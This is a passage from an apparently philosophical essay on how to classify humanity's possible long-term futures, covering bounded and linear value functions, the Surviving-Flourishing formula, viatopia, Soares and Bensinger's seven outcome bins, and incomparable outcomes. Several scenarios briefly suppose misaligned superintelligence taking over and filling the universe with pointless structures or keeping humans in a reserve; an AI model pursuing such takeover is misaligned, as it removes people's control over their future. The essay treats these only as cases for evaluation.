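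A rich and free society could make mistakes of the same kind. It might, for example, fill the universe with "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss who have no real autonomy and never grow. This may be close to ideal if conscious experience is all that matters for wellbeing, but it lacks nearly everything of value if knowledge, friendship and achievement matter too. A society that chose lives full of striving and achievement instead would run the opposite risk, because if only conscious experience matters, it would be wasting resources that could have supported far more bliss.

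Digital minds present a similar dilemma. If people own them as they now own software, the great majority of beings may live much worse lives than they could have. If digital minds instead get full voting rights, their numbers may grow so fast that they soon control society, which would be a disaster on any view that gives special importance to human values. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not say which choice is right, and they think there is often no safe option that would be great on most reasonable moral views.

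Some mistakes would be hard to notice because the cost in any one year is small. Suppose the people of 2100 care 2% less about each year than about the one before it, when in fact all years matter equally. They would accept a policy that made the next year better by one unit and every year from 2300 onwards, for a million years, worse by half a unit. With the discount, the losses add up to about 0.44 units, less than the gain. Without it, they add up to nearly 500,000. (MacAskill's collection has a version of this example in which the losses start in 2250, but the discounted losses would then be about 1.2 units, and even the people of 2100 would reject the policy.)

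Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a single flaw could do so much damage because the value of the future may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. In their toy model, each factor gets a random score between 0 and 1. The average score is 0.5, but with five factors the average product is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores only 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. If 0.48 is the best feasible score, fewer than 2% of futures reach even half of it.

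A future can also do well in nearly every respect and still fail. If five factors score 0.95 and a sixth scores 0.03, the average is 0.80 but the product is 0.023.

The result depends entirely on multiplying the factors. If value were their average, the last example would be a mostly-great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill support their model with analogies, such as a life that goes well in every way except for severe depression, which may be much closer to the median life than to the best one. The model is convincing for some pairs of factors, such as the number of people and how good their lives are, since a huge population adds no value if the lives are worthless. It is less convincing for diversity, because people's happiness does not obviously lose most of its value when they are very similar.

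People living in a flawed future might not be able to tell that it is flawed. They could engineer their own preferences, and those of their children, so that everyone is content with mediocre circumstances. Their satisfaction would then be poor evidence that they had reached a near-best future.

### Common-sense utopia on two scales

Common-sense utopia's score depends mostly on how value grows with scale. A value function, which gives each future a number, is bounded if there is a ceiling that no possible future can exceed, and unbounded otherwise. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most plausible unbounded functions are roughly linear, so that twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. Totalism is the standard example.

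Let *x* be the number of star systems that people have filled with flourishing life. MacAskill's collection puts the number of stars humanity could ever affect at 10²², so treat *x* = 10²² as the best feasible future. Two possible value functions are

Linear: L(*x*) = *x* / 10²²

Bounded: B(*x*) = *x* / (*x* + 0.25)

The second function rises steeply at first, then flattens out just below 1. The figure of 0.25 is chosen so that one flourishing star system scores 0.8.

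| Flourishing star systems | Linear score | Bounded score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (extinction) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (Common-sense utopia) | 10⁻²² | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻²² | 0.92 |
| 500 billion (an average galaxy) | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | just under 1 |
| 10²² (best feasible) | 1 | just under 1 |

Common-sense utopia is mostly great on the bounded scale, where three star systems like it would be near-best, but it is almost indistinguishable in value from extinction on the linear scale. In an illustration, Moorhouse and MacAskill assign it 0.8 on bounded views and 0.0001 on an unbounded one, where 0.0001 stands for any very small positive number.

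The choice of function can determine whether this future is classified as good or existential. Suppose the expected value of humanity's future is 0.1 on both scales, and then some event makes Common-sense utopia certain and permanent. Expected value rises to 0.8 on the bounded scale but falls to almost nothing on the linear scale. On the linear scale, the event is therefore an existential catastrophe by the expected-value definition, even though it leaves everyone very happy.

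Many people would take this as a reason to reject linear views, and gambles make the problem worse. A gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, and extinction otherwise, is worth at least 0.00001 × 0.9 = 0.000009. On the linear scale, this is about 90 quadrillion times the value of a guaranteed Common-sense utopia, while on the bounded scale the guarantee is worth nearly 90,000 times as much as the gamble. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that linear views can seem fanatical for this reason.

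Linear views are also demanding about how people use the resources. Because each parcel of resources adds its value separately, some arrangement must produce the most value for the resources it uses, and the best future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. It might be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect nearly every other arrangement to produce far less value, so even a free and happy civilisation that filled the universe could miss most of the possible value.

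Their evidence for this gap includes Bertrand Russell's remark, which they admit is probably hyperbole, that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. They also cite a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. These examples support the modest claim that human experiences vary a lot, but they are weak evidence about minds that nobody has built. The intensity of an experience may also be a poor guide to its value.

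### Why most bounded views are fussy too

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that few bounded views work like the function B, which seems to offer an easy way to avoid these conclusions. Their reasons can be tested on B.

The most natural bounded view puts a ceiling on the value of the whole universe, including any aliens. Suppose that distant aliens already have 10³⁰ flourishing star systems. The universe is then so near its ceiling that even 10²² more systems would add very little value. The value curve is nearly straight over such a short stretch, so one extra system would add almost exactly 1/10²² of what all 10²² would add. Common-sense utopia would therefore achieve about 1/10²² of the value humanity could have added, as it does on the linear scale.

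To avoid this, the ceiling must apply only to the difference humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill see serious problems with such views. For instance, such a view can rank one option above a second even when the second gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of value. Anyone who accepts this implication must still decide how to combine good things with bad ones.

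One method is to score the goods and the bads separately and then subtract. Suppose humanity fills every reachable star system with flourishing life except for one, which is full of suffering. The goods score almost 1 and the bads score B(1) = 0.8, so the total is about 0.2. A single bad system in 10²² puts this civilisation below the mostly-great threshold, and below Common-sense utopia. If suffering counts for more than happiness, or if there is no limit to how bad things can get, an even smaller amount of suffering would be enough.

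The other method subtracts the bads from the goods first, then applies the curve to what is left. The same civilisation now scores almost 1, and Moorhouse and MacAskill accept only this kind of view as probably easygoing. But suppose a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancel out a million galaxies of flourishing, for a total of 0. If one more star system then becomes a Common-sense utopia, the score jumps to 0.8. It is hard to believe that so small a change could turn a universe no better than extinction into a mostly-great one.

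On a view of this type, extinction may also be preferable. In one illustration, the worst feasible future scores −10,000 and the best scores 1. A chance of the worst future greater than 1 in 10,001 then outweighs the near-certainty of the best one.

These objections show that an easygoing view has problems, but so do linear views, and readers may reasonably be more confident that Common-sense utopia is a great outcome than they are in any formula for adding up value. The argument also leaves out views on which some futures cannot be compared. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse described a person who needs only their own part of the world to go well and the rest of the future to avoid anything morally repugnant. For that person, a great future might be fairly easy to reach. He thought such views less tenable than they first appear, though "not totally doomed".

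Someone unsure which view is right could average the scores. With equal confidence in two bounded views and one unbounded view, Common-sense utopia gets (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.0001) / 3, or about 0.53, which just passes the mostly-great threshold. But this average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view, which has a consequence Moorhouse and MacAskill call absurd. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery would have cut the weight of the unbounded view to less than a billionth of what it was. The methods Moorhouse and MacAskill find more plausible give unbounded views more influence over choices between futures better than extinction, which makes the combined standard fussy.

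### Surviving and Flourishing

If good futures differ this much in value, an OK outcome may still miss most of the achievable value. MacAskill makes this point with two quantities. Surviving is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, such as from extinction or permanent disempowerment. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids such a loss, as a fraction of the best feasible value. Since the future is worth roughly zero if humanity doesn't avoid it, the expected value of the future is Surviving × Flourishing.

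In his illustration, Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, figures he says are close to his own views. The future then has an expected value of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Eliminating all risk to survival would raise this to 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would produce the same gain. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would raise the expected value to 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large.

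Writing S for Surviving and F for Flourishing, the ratio of the two gains is

S(1 − F) / [F(1 − S)]

The ratio is above 1 whenever S is greater than F. It is 361 if S is 95% and F is 5%, and 9,801 if S is 99% and F is 1%. A reader who thinks survival unlikely, or who holds an easygoing view and so puts F at 90%, will get the opposite result. If S is 80% and F is 90%, ensuring survival is worth 2.25 times as much as perfecting the future.

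This comparison is between the sizes of two problems, Surviving and Flourishing, and neither has a known complete solution. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his position is that people may be unable to improve Flourishing, so he claims only that it is roughly as high a priority as Surviving. He also notes that survival work may be less valuable than the formula implies. A world that needs saving is more likely to be badly coordinated or otherwise vulnerable, so its future after the rescue may be worse than average.

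### Wonderful futures with tiny scores

Calling a future nearly worthless sounds perverse when it would be far better than any society that has ever existed. Moorhouse, who warned against calling such futures barren, described this in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* as a possible "missing mood" in his own framework. He answered that the joy, freedom and discovery in Common-sense utopia would be entirely real, and could far exceed all the good that people have enjoyed so far.

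The answer works as long as nobody takes a low score to mean that a future is bad. But the definition of Surviving refers to avoiding a near-zero-value future. On a linear scale, Common-sense utopia has near-zero value, so a literal reading of the definition would make it a failure to survive. MacAskill plainly does not intend this, since the failures he names are extinction and permanent disempowerment. A classification that includes Common-sense utopia needs to state whether it measures distance from the best future or improvement on the present.

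A reader in the same thread objected that if near-best futures are so hard to reach, people who aim at them will probably fail, and might do better to look for reliable improvements to the present world. Moorhouse agreed that maximising the chance of a great future could be a bad strategy, for instance if it meant centralising power and hoping that the ruler chose well. He defended a weaker rule of considering whether an action makes great futures more likely. He also hoped that aiming high and improving things gradually would usually lead to similar actions, since both give reasons to oppose concentrated power.

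### Levels and changes

The four standards are based on the level a future reaches. An existential eucatastrophe is instead an event that greatly raises expected value, whatever the level before or after it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that the origin of life on Earth was probably one. The rise of multicellular life and of intelligence may have been others, to the extent that they were not inevitable.

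They also include getting through any "great filter", a step in the development of life or civilisation that has a small chance of success. If the chance is 1% and the future beyond the filter is worth 0.5, success raises expected value from 0.005 to 0.5.

A large improvement does not guarantee a good outcome. An event that raised humanity's expected value from 0.01% to 1% of the best feasible value would be a hundredfold gain, but would still leave it far below the best. A civilisation that could already expect 90% would have excellent prospects but no room for another eucatastrophe.

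Measuring changes also affects how one describes missed opportunities. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that Bostrom's definition compares humanity with the most optimistic potential it could reach, so under that definition failing to bring about a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe. They find it more natural to treat the two separately. If life never arises on a planet where it might have, few people would call the billions of empty years an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call the chance of a eucatastrophe "existential hope", and think people already pursue it when they try to prepare the world for whatever obstacles come.

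### Viatopia

All the demanding standards require some idea of what a very good future would contain, and people disagree about that. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* says that people seem to agree more easily on what counts as disaster than on what counts as flourishing. Nearly all value systems condemn mass suffering, extinction and permanent disempowerment, while a positive vision requires choosing between values. The essay offers this as a general impression, without survey evidence. The claim is plausible for the extreme cases, but the rival accounts of what is catastrophic about today's world suggest that the agreement does not extend very far.

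MacAskill proposes dealing with the disagreement by defining success without describing the end state. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines viatopia as a halfway stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. Similarly, a teenager who does not know what to do in life can still see that a good education will keep options open.

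Viatopia differs from utopianism, which picks an ideal society and aims at it. Each generation's utopias have tended to horrify later generations, and MacAskill expects ours to do the same. Viatopia also differs from solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which the philosopher Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering" and the futurist Kevin Kelly later called "protopianism". MacAskill thinks that method would fail during the arrival of superintelligence, when many huge problems will come at once and people will need a way to choose between them. For example, they might have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser and safer first.

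He describes viatopia in more detail by borrowing from the political philosopher John Rawls, who called things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought, "primary goods". A society might have primary goods too. Forethought's provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid war. A viatopia would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and help better arguments win over time. One version of the idea is the "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from calamity and works out what the most flourishing society would be.

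One advantage of viatopia as a standard for good outcomes is that people could try to recognise it before history ends and without settling the dispute between linear and bounded views. But viatopia is a state of the world, so it cannot replace a classification of complete histories. A society could enter it and still end badly through bad luck or bad choices. The definition also doesn't specify how likely a near-best future must be for a society to count as "on track". A 30% chance might be very good by present standards, but failure would still be more likely than success.

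*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* groups viatopia with other "waypoint futures" and identifies two assumptions behind them: that what people learn by waiting is worth more than what they lose by delaying, and that the institutions that keep options open don't become a form of lock-in themselves. The second could be hard to satisfy, because an institution strong enough to stop anyone from settling the future too early might also be able to block a later decision.

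## Ambivalent outcomes: middling, neutral, mixed, uncertain or incomparable

Once somebody has picked out the existential catastrophes and the good outcomes, the ambivalent outcomes are whatever remains. They need not have much in common, and people use the middle label for five different things:

- A middling outcome is clearly better than an empty world but far below the best feasible future.
- A neutral outcome has a value close to the zero point.
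- A mixed outcome contains large goods beside large bads, whatever they add up to.
- An uncertain outcome has a value that the person judging it cannot determine.
- An incomparable outcome is neither better than some alternative, nor worse, nor equally good, even in the eyes of someone who knows all the relevant facts.

An outcome can fit several of these descriptions. If the goods and bads in Divided cosmos cancel out, that outcome is both mixed and neutral. Uncertainty depends on who is judging, since one person may know the value of a future when another does not. Incomparability is a relation between two outcomes, so calling a future incomparable means little without naming the other outcome.

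Some people doubt that many outcomes fall in the middle group. According to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, many people who think superintelligence is coming believe that the future will go either very well or very badly, depending on whether people succeed in aligning AI. People who expect middling futures to be rare still need a way to recognise one.

### Seven bins

In 2022 Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, divided the whole range of outcomes into seven bins and gave most of them a concrete benchmark. They use "reachable universe" to mean everything humanity could reach before it met the cosmic horizon or the well-defended borders of an alien civilisation.

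| Bin | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | Futures that achieve at least 95% of the potential value |
| Weak Utopia | Futures that lose more than 5%, but are at least as good as filling the reachable universe with computers that run splendid, merely human civilisations |
| Pretty Good | Worse futures that are at least as good as filling the reachable universe with lives like that of a typical, fairly happy person in 2022 |
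| Conscious Meh | Futures worse than that but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious Meh | Futures in the same range of value, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak Dystopia | Futures worse than an empty universe, but short of the worst |
| Strong Dystopia | Futures about as bad as physics allows |

Empty world and Squiggle world both belong in Unconscious Meh, near the middle of the list, although nearly every definition of existential catastrophe includes them. A critic raised the same difficulty with another scheme, which had separate bins for "middling" worlds and for worlds run by misaligned AI, pointing out that extinction is middling compared with both utopia and dystopia.

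The labels "neutral" and "existential" can conflict because "neutral" describes a level of value and "existential" describes a loss. A future with a value near zero is ambivalent only if no event along the way destroyed humanity's better prospects. For example, humanity might keep its potential but never use it.

The Pretty Good benchmark is extremely demanding, despite its modest name. Suppose Common-sense utopia has a hundred billion people in one star system, and the benchmark has the same number in each of 10²² systems. Even if one life in the utopia is worth a thousand lives in the benchmark, the benchmark is 10¹⁹ times as valuable under totalism. Common-sense utopia therefore falls into one of the Meh bins.

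The seven bins work as intended only if value keeps growing with scale. On the bounded curve used earlier, B(*x*) = *x* / (*x* + 0.25), one flourishing star system scores 0.8, and the Pretty Good benchmark scores almost exactly 1. Any future that meets the benchmark would then achieve more than 95% of the potential value and count as a Strong Utopia, which leaves the Weak Utopia and Pretty Good bins empty. A future worth 0.8 would still count as "meh".

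Other writers have used "middling" in an equally demanding way. One writer, addressing utilitarians, described a future as "mediocre" even though it had 10 billion happy humans for every star in the reachable galaxies. The writer estimated that a civilisation which spent every joule on producing positive experiences would create at least 10¹⁵ times as much value. A reader replied that a superintelligence aligned with normal human values seemed like a big win. They agreed about what the future contained, but the writer compared it with the best possible future and the reader compared it with the present.

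### Soares's probabilities

Soares estimated how likely each bin was in four scenarios:

- ASI-boosted humans: people solve the problem of aiming artificial superintelligence (ASI) at what they would ideally want.
- Unboosted humans: people carry on without ever developing advanced AI or radically increasing their own intelligence.
- ASI-boosted aliens: a random alien species that has solved its own alignment problem arrives tomorrow and takes over our part of the universe.
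- Misaligned AI: people build a superintelligence that does not aim at what they would ideally want.

He expected value to fall by a large factor at each step down this list, and he called his numbers rough, unstable and off the cuff. For unboosted humans he gave odds of 1 : 5 : 7 : 5 : 14 : 1 for the first six bins, with almost nothing for the last. He gave separate odds of 10 : 50 : 2 : 5 : 5 : 1 for the case where no alien power ever overruns them. As percentages, these are:

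| Bin | Unboosted humans | Unboosted humans whom nobody overruns |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | 3% | 14% |
| Weak Utopia | 15% | 68% |
| Pretty Good | 21% | 3% |
| Conscious Meh | 15% | 7% |
| Unconscious Meh | 42% | 7% |
| Weak Dystopia | 3% | 1% |
| Strong Dystopia | under 0.5% | under 0.5% |

The columns differ because Soares thinks a humanity without superintelligence would probably lose its part of the universe. He gives a 50% chance that evolved aliens take it, a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens does, and a 20% chance that humans keep control. The last case contributes about 0.2 × 82% = 16 percentage points of the 18% chance of a utopia. So the combined 79% probability of a middling or neutral future mostly reflects his guesses about aliens. The second column is more relevant for readers who expect humanity never to meet any.

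In the misaligned AI scenario, Soares expects Unconscious Meh by default, with the reachable universe full of tiny, pointless molecular structures. He is about 90% confident that, of hundreds of unrelated superintelligences created at random, fewer than 1% would be conscious. He expects alien futures to vary more, with most being "pretty good" or "meh". He expects conscious aliens to produce most of the very good and very bad ones, since they are more likely to have goals that involve consciousness.

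He gives Strong Dystopia a probability of almost zero in every scenario, because it would require something to aim at the opposite of what humans value. One reader wondered why people were also so confident that misaligned AI would not produce a Weak Dystopia. Developers train current systems to predict humans, so a system might end up with a distorted version of a human goal, which could involve suffering. Another reader answered that such training is too crude for the result to resemble anything people care about, good or bad. Nobody has evidence that settles this, and whether to classify the outcome as "neutral" or "worse than nothing" depends on it.

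Soares and Bensinger invited readers to enter their own estimates. One reader started but gave up because the essay never defines "value". The reader didn't know whether to answer according to their own values or humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (roughly, what humans would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be). Bensinger told the reader to use their own idea of what makes outcomes better or worse, though he thought extrapolated volition was a good rough guide to it.

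This makes the answers hard to compare. If one person gives Pretty Good 40% and another gives it 5%, they may expect different futures, or expect the same future but value it differently. Soares finds it plausible that, on reflection, humanity would strongly prefer a universe of unconscious aliens with a rich culture to an empty one. Someone who thinks only conscious beings matter would see no value in that universe.

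### Mixed outcomes

Suppose the best feasible future is worth 100. In Divided cosmos, the flourishing regions are worth +60, the regions full of suffering −50, and the wasted regions 0. A second future, a dull world, has no suffering and only modest happiness, and is worth +10 in total.

Both futures total +10, so they are equally good under totalism, which only adds up welfare. Giving suffering extra weight makes Divided cosmos worse but leaves the dull world at +10. If each unit of suffering counts 1.2 times as much as a unit of happiness, Divided cosmos is worth 60 − 1.2 × 50 = 0. If it counts twice as much, the total is −40. On some stronger suffering-focused views, no amount of happiness can offset severe suffering.

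Bounded views can assign the two futures different values even without giving extra weight to suffering. If each unit is one star system and we use the curve B again, scoring goods and bads separately gives Divided cosmos B(60) − B(50), or about 0.0008, and the dull world B(10), or about 0.98. Subtracting bads from goods before applying B gives both futures about 0.98. Whether Divided cosmos is nearly worthless or nearly ideal therefore depends on the order of two calculations, which few people have an opinion on.

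Another reason to distinguish them is that a gain may not make up for a loss. *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang 2013) describes the idea that a gain in one value sometimes cannot make up for a loss in another. It connects this idea with the political philosopher John Rawls's doctrine of the separateness of persons, on which one person's benefit does not compensate another for hardship. The people who suffer in Divided cosmos get nothing from the happiness of people in distant galaxies. The two futures may still be rankable, because one option can be better overall even if it involves a loss that nothing makes up for.

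Utilitarians disagree about mixed outcomes. In an online debate, one participant wrote that utilitarians would not worry much about 10³⁰ suffering people in a universe with 10⁴⁰ flourishing ones, or one suffering person for every ten billion flourishing. Another replied that they were a utilitarian and found this outcome extremely awful.

Estimates of mixed outcomes are also more sensitive to error. If estimates of each good and bad could be wrong by 20% either way, the dull world is worth between 8 and 12. The goods in Divided cosmos could be anywhere from 48 to 72 and the bads from 40 to 60, so the total is between −12 and +32. A small error about the size of the happy or the unhappy regions can therefore change whether Divided cosmos is better than extinction, while the dull world remains better across its whole range. There is thus a case for reporting goods and bads separately, even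 for someone who believes that only the total matters.

### Uncertain value

Someone judging an outcome may know only part of its history. Suppose AI minds replace humanity and build a vast civilisation, and nobody can tell whether they are conscious. The future is worth 0.8 if they are conscious and 0 if they are not. With even odds, the expected value is 0.4, which looks like a middling score even though neither possible future is middling.

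The difference matters because research can improve the choice when an outcome's value is uncertain. Suppose the alternative to this civilisation is a future certain to be worth 0.5. Someone who must choose now should take the alternative, since 0.5 is more than the AI civilisation's expected value of 0.4. Someone who can first find out whether the minds are conscious will choose the AI civilisation if they are and the alternative if they are not, for an expected value of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. Finding out is therefore worth up to 0.15. If the civilisation were known to be worth exactly 0.4, research into its value would be worth nothing, because the alternative would already be the better choice.

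A person can also know every relevant fact about an outcome and still be unsure how good it is because of moral uncertainty, which means not knowing which moral view is right. In one online discussion about life after superhuman AI, a participant would have chosen a "grand theme park full of delightful experience machines" over the present world, and certainly over extinction. Another thought that a supposedly good ending, in which machines gradually take over every human skill and interaction, was in many ways worse than a sudden death for everyone. Somebody who finds both positions persuasive doesn't know whether such a future is above or below the zero point, and more facts about the machines may not help.

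More reflection might help someone who is undecided. They could ask whether the value of being useful depends on other people's need, or whether it would remain in games and friendships that nobody needs. Soares similarly thinks humanity should not rush to settle the moral status of unconscious beings while its understanding of minds and morality is immature. Advice to keep reflecting assumes that these questions have answers.

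### Outcomes that cannot be ranked

Perhaps there is sometimes no answer to how two outcomes compare. Someone may carefully compare Common-sense utopia, where humans survive, with Happy successors, where AI minds replace them, and judge that neither is better. The small-improvement argument, made famous by the philosopher Joseph Raz, challenges the natural inference that they must be equally good.

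1. Common-sense utopia is neither better nor worse than Happy successors.
2. Take an improved version of Common-sense utopia in which everyone enjoys one more pleasant afternoon each year. It is better than the original.
3. The improved version is still not better than Happy successors. An extra afternoon a year hardly settles whether the survival of humanity matters more than the richer lives of its successors.
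4. If the two original futures were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. The improved version would then have to be better than Happy successors, which contradicts step 3. So the two are not equally good.

If neither of two outcomes is better than the other and they are not equally good, Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, call them "incommensurable". They use "incomparable" more narrowly, for pairs with no positive value relation at all, so incommensurable outcomes could still stand in a fourth relation.

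A totalist would reject the argument at its first step. If only the sum of welfare matters, one of these futures almost certainly has more of it, and in an exact tie the extra afternoons would make the future that has them better. The argument works for people who think that several things matter, such as happiness and the continuation of humanity, and who can't say how much of one would make up for a loss of the other. Even for them, the difficulty is in comparing overall value, since the futures can be compared in some particular respects. Chang insists that every comparison is made with respect to something, and Happy successors is plainly worse for human survival but may be better in the quality of experience.

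The simplest rival explanation is that one future is better but we don't know which. In that case, step 1 is false and the outcome is uncertain rather than incomparable. Another explanation, from the philosopher John Broome, is that "better than" is vague. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs more exactly doesn't help. Similarly, it might be neither true nor false that Common-sense utopia is better. In *The small improvement argument*, Espinoza (2008) objects that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy.

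Broome also argues that vagueness rules out incomparability. Versions of Common-sense utopia can be arranged in a long series, from one that is clearly worse than Happy successors to one that is clearly better. If there is a zone of incomparable versions in the middle, it presumably has a blurred upper edge, where it is false that Happy successors is better but neither true nor false that the utopia is better. Broome's "collapsing principle" holds that whenever it is false that *y* is better than *x* and not false that *x* is better than *y*, *x* is better than *y*. The utopia would then be better at the blurred edge, which means the edge would actually be sharp. Broome finds a perfectly sharp edge implausible, so he concludes that it is vague which outcome is better throughout the middle zone.

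The argument depends on the collapsing principle, and several philosophers have offered counterexamples to it. The principle draws a definite verdict from a slight asymmetry between two claims, one false and one merely unsettled, and that asymmetry may not justify the verdict. Defenders of vagueness have a second argument that doesn't use the principle. Everyone already accepts that words are vague, so if vagueness explains the hard cases, we don't need a more mysterious explanation.

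Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, defends a fourth relation, "on a par". Two items on a par are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Her argument for comparability uses a chain of small changes and can be adapted to these futures. We can make the people in Common-sense utopia very slightly less happy, and repeat this until their society is joyless and clearly worse than Happy successors. Because it is worse, it is comparable with Happy successors. Chang thinks that a small change in one respect cannot make the difference between comparable and incomparable. If she is right, every earlier version, including the original utopia, is also comparable with Happy successors.

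This resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing a single grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing grains one by one eventually leaves no heap. Anyone who distrusts that reasoning about sand has grounds to distrust it here. Still, many people recognise the relation that parity describes, in which two very different futures are comparable in value without being equally good.

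The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Wlodek Rabinowicz's account of parity, on which two things are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. If the two futures are on a par in this sense, someone who hopes for human survival and someone who hopes for happier successors could disagree without either being mistaken.

Moral uncertainty can cause the same reluctance to rank outcomes, but a small improvement affects it differently. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that Common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 and Happy successors 0.2, and a 50% chance of the reverse. Each then has an expected value of 0.5. Adding 0.001 to the utopia's value raises its expected value to 0.501, which gives this person a reason to choose it even though they still don't know which future is better. If the two futures are instead incomparable or on a par, the extra 0.001 need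 not favour either choice.

### Choosing among ambivalent outcomes

Middling outcomes pose no special difficulty for choice. A future worth 0.3 is better than one worth 0.2, even though both belong to the same group. People can rank mixed outcomes in the same way once they have decided how to weigh the good against the bad. Uncertain outcomes give people a reason to investigate, as long as they expect what they learn to be worth the delay.

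Whether anyone can justify choosing between incomparable outcomes depends on the standard of justification. If the chosen option must be at least as good as every alternative, nobody could justify choosing either Common-sense utopia or Happy successors. A weaker standard requires only that no alternative be better, and it permits choosing either. Chang notes a widespread belief that people cannot rationally justify a choice between incomparable options and can only pick one arbitrarily. She thinks a justified choice is possible if the futures are on a par instead.

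Under the permissive standard, a society can make a series of permissible switches and end up with a worse plan than it started with. Suppose it plans for Common-sense utopia, switches to Happy successors, then switches to a slightly worse version of Common-sense utopia. Each switch is permissible if this worse version is still incomparable with Happy successors. Broome answers that people may change their minds if they repudiate the earlier choice, but cannot sensibly endorse both choices at once. Chang answers that someone who commits to one of two options on a par creates a new reason to stick to it. Either answer would be hard to apply over centuries, when the people who made the commitment are dead and their successors never agreed to it.

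The philosopher Caspar Hare raises a puzzle about choice under risk. Suppose one policy leads to an improved Common-sense utopia if a coin lands heads and an improved Happy successors if it lands tails. A second policy leads to the ordinary Happy successors on heads and the ordinary Common-sense utopia on tails. Whichever kind of future the first policy produces, it produces the improved version, and Hare argues that one should choose it. But however the coin lands, the first policy's result is not better than the second's. If Hare is right, one can have a reason to prefer a policy without being able to say that it will turn out better on either result of the coin toss.

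Parity also undermines a familiar and seemingly safe principle for judging whole populations, that a future is better if it is better for someone and not worse for anyone. Hedden shows that this principle leads to cycles when lives can be on a par. A cycle arises, for example, if two people can each live a human or a digital life, in an ordinary or a slightly improved version, and any human life is on a par with any digital one.

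| Future | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| A | Improved human | Ordinary digital |
| B | Ordinary human | Improved human |
| C | Improved digital | Ordinary human |
| D | Ordinary digital | Improved digital |

A is better than B for the first person and not worse for the second, so the principle ranks A above B. By the same reasoning, it ranks B above C, C above D, and D above A. A ranking cannot be circular, so the principle must be false. Requiring a future to be "at least as good" for everyone else, instead of "not worse", avoids the cycle but leaves all four futures unranked. Hedden argues that several influential arguments in population ethics depend on the faulty version.

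People who cannot rank two futures seldom know whether the futures are incomparable or they are just uncertain which is better. If they mistake incomparability for uncertainty, they waste time looking for an answer that does not exist. The opposite mistake is usually much more serious when the choice is as permanent as replacing humanity, because they may pick the worse future when they could have identified the better one with more thought.

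## How moral theories move the boundaries

Totalism counts every happy life as a gain, whoever lives it and whenever it begins. Many people reject this. Some think a future can be bad only if it is bad for somebody in particular, and others care much more about preventing misery than about creating happiness. On these views, several of the example futures belong in a different category than they do under totalism.

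### Counting only people who exist

Person-affecting views hold that one future is better than another only if it is better for someone. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) sums up the idea as "making people happy, not happy people", adapting a slogan of the philosopher Jan Narveson. In the paper's example, the view favours helping a million people who are in pain over creating ten million new people, even if all the new people would be happy. The view also implies that if humanity dies out, the trillions who might have lived later lose nothing, because they never exist.

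On the strictest version, only the interests of people now alive count. The table compares its verdicts with those of totalism.

| Future | Totalism | Only people now alive count |
|---|---|---|
| Empty world | Existential | Existential if people are killed, but a small loss if they live out their lives without having children |
| Squiggle world | Existential | Same as Empty world |
| Human reserve | Existential | Good, if the people whom the AI keeps comfortable are those alive now |
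| Happy successors | Good | Same as Empty world |
| Locked dictatorship | Existential | Existential if it ruins their lives, but what happens after their deaths makes no difference |
| Common-sense utopia | Nearly worthless beside the best feasible future | Good, if people now alive live to enjoy it |
| Divided cosmos | Ambivalent | Depends on the region where they live |

Human reserve moves from existential to good, because the wasted galaxies are no loss to anyone alive and people who live comfortably under AI rule may be much better off than they are now. Happy successors moves in the opposite direction, because the happiness of the AI minds does not benefit the humans they replace.

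On this view, how bad extinction is depends mostly on how many people it kills. *High risk, low reward*, a paper on the value of reducing existential risk, starts with two wars imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The first kills 99% of humanity and the second kills everyone. Parfit thought the second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent everything that later generations could have done. But with eight billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills 80 million more. If nobody else counts, the second is about 1% worse. Both wars are then existential catastrophes, judged by the size of the loss. A totalist who expected the survivors of the first war to recover would use the term only for the second.

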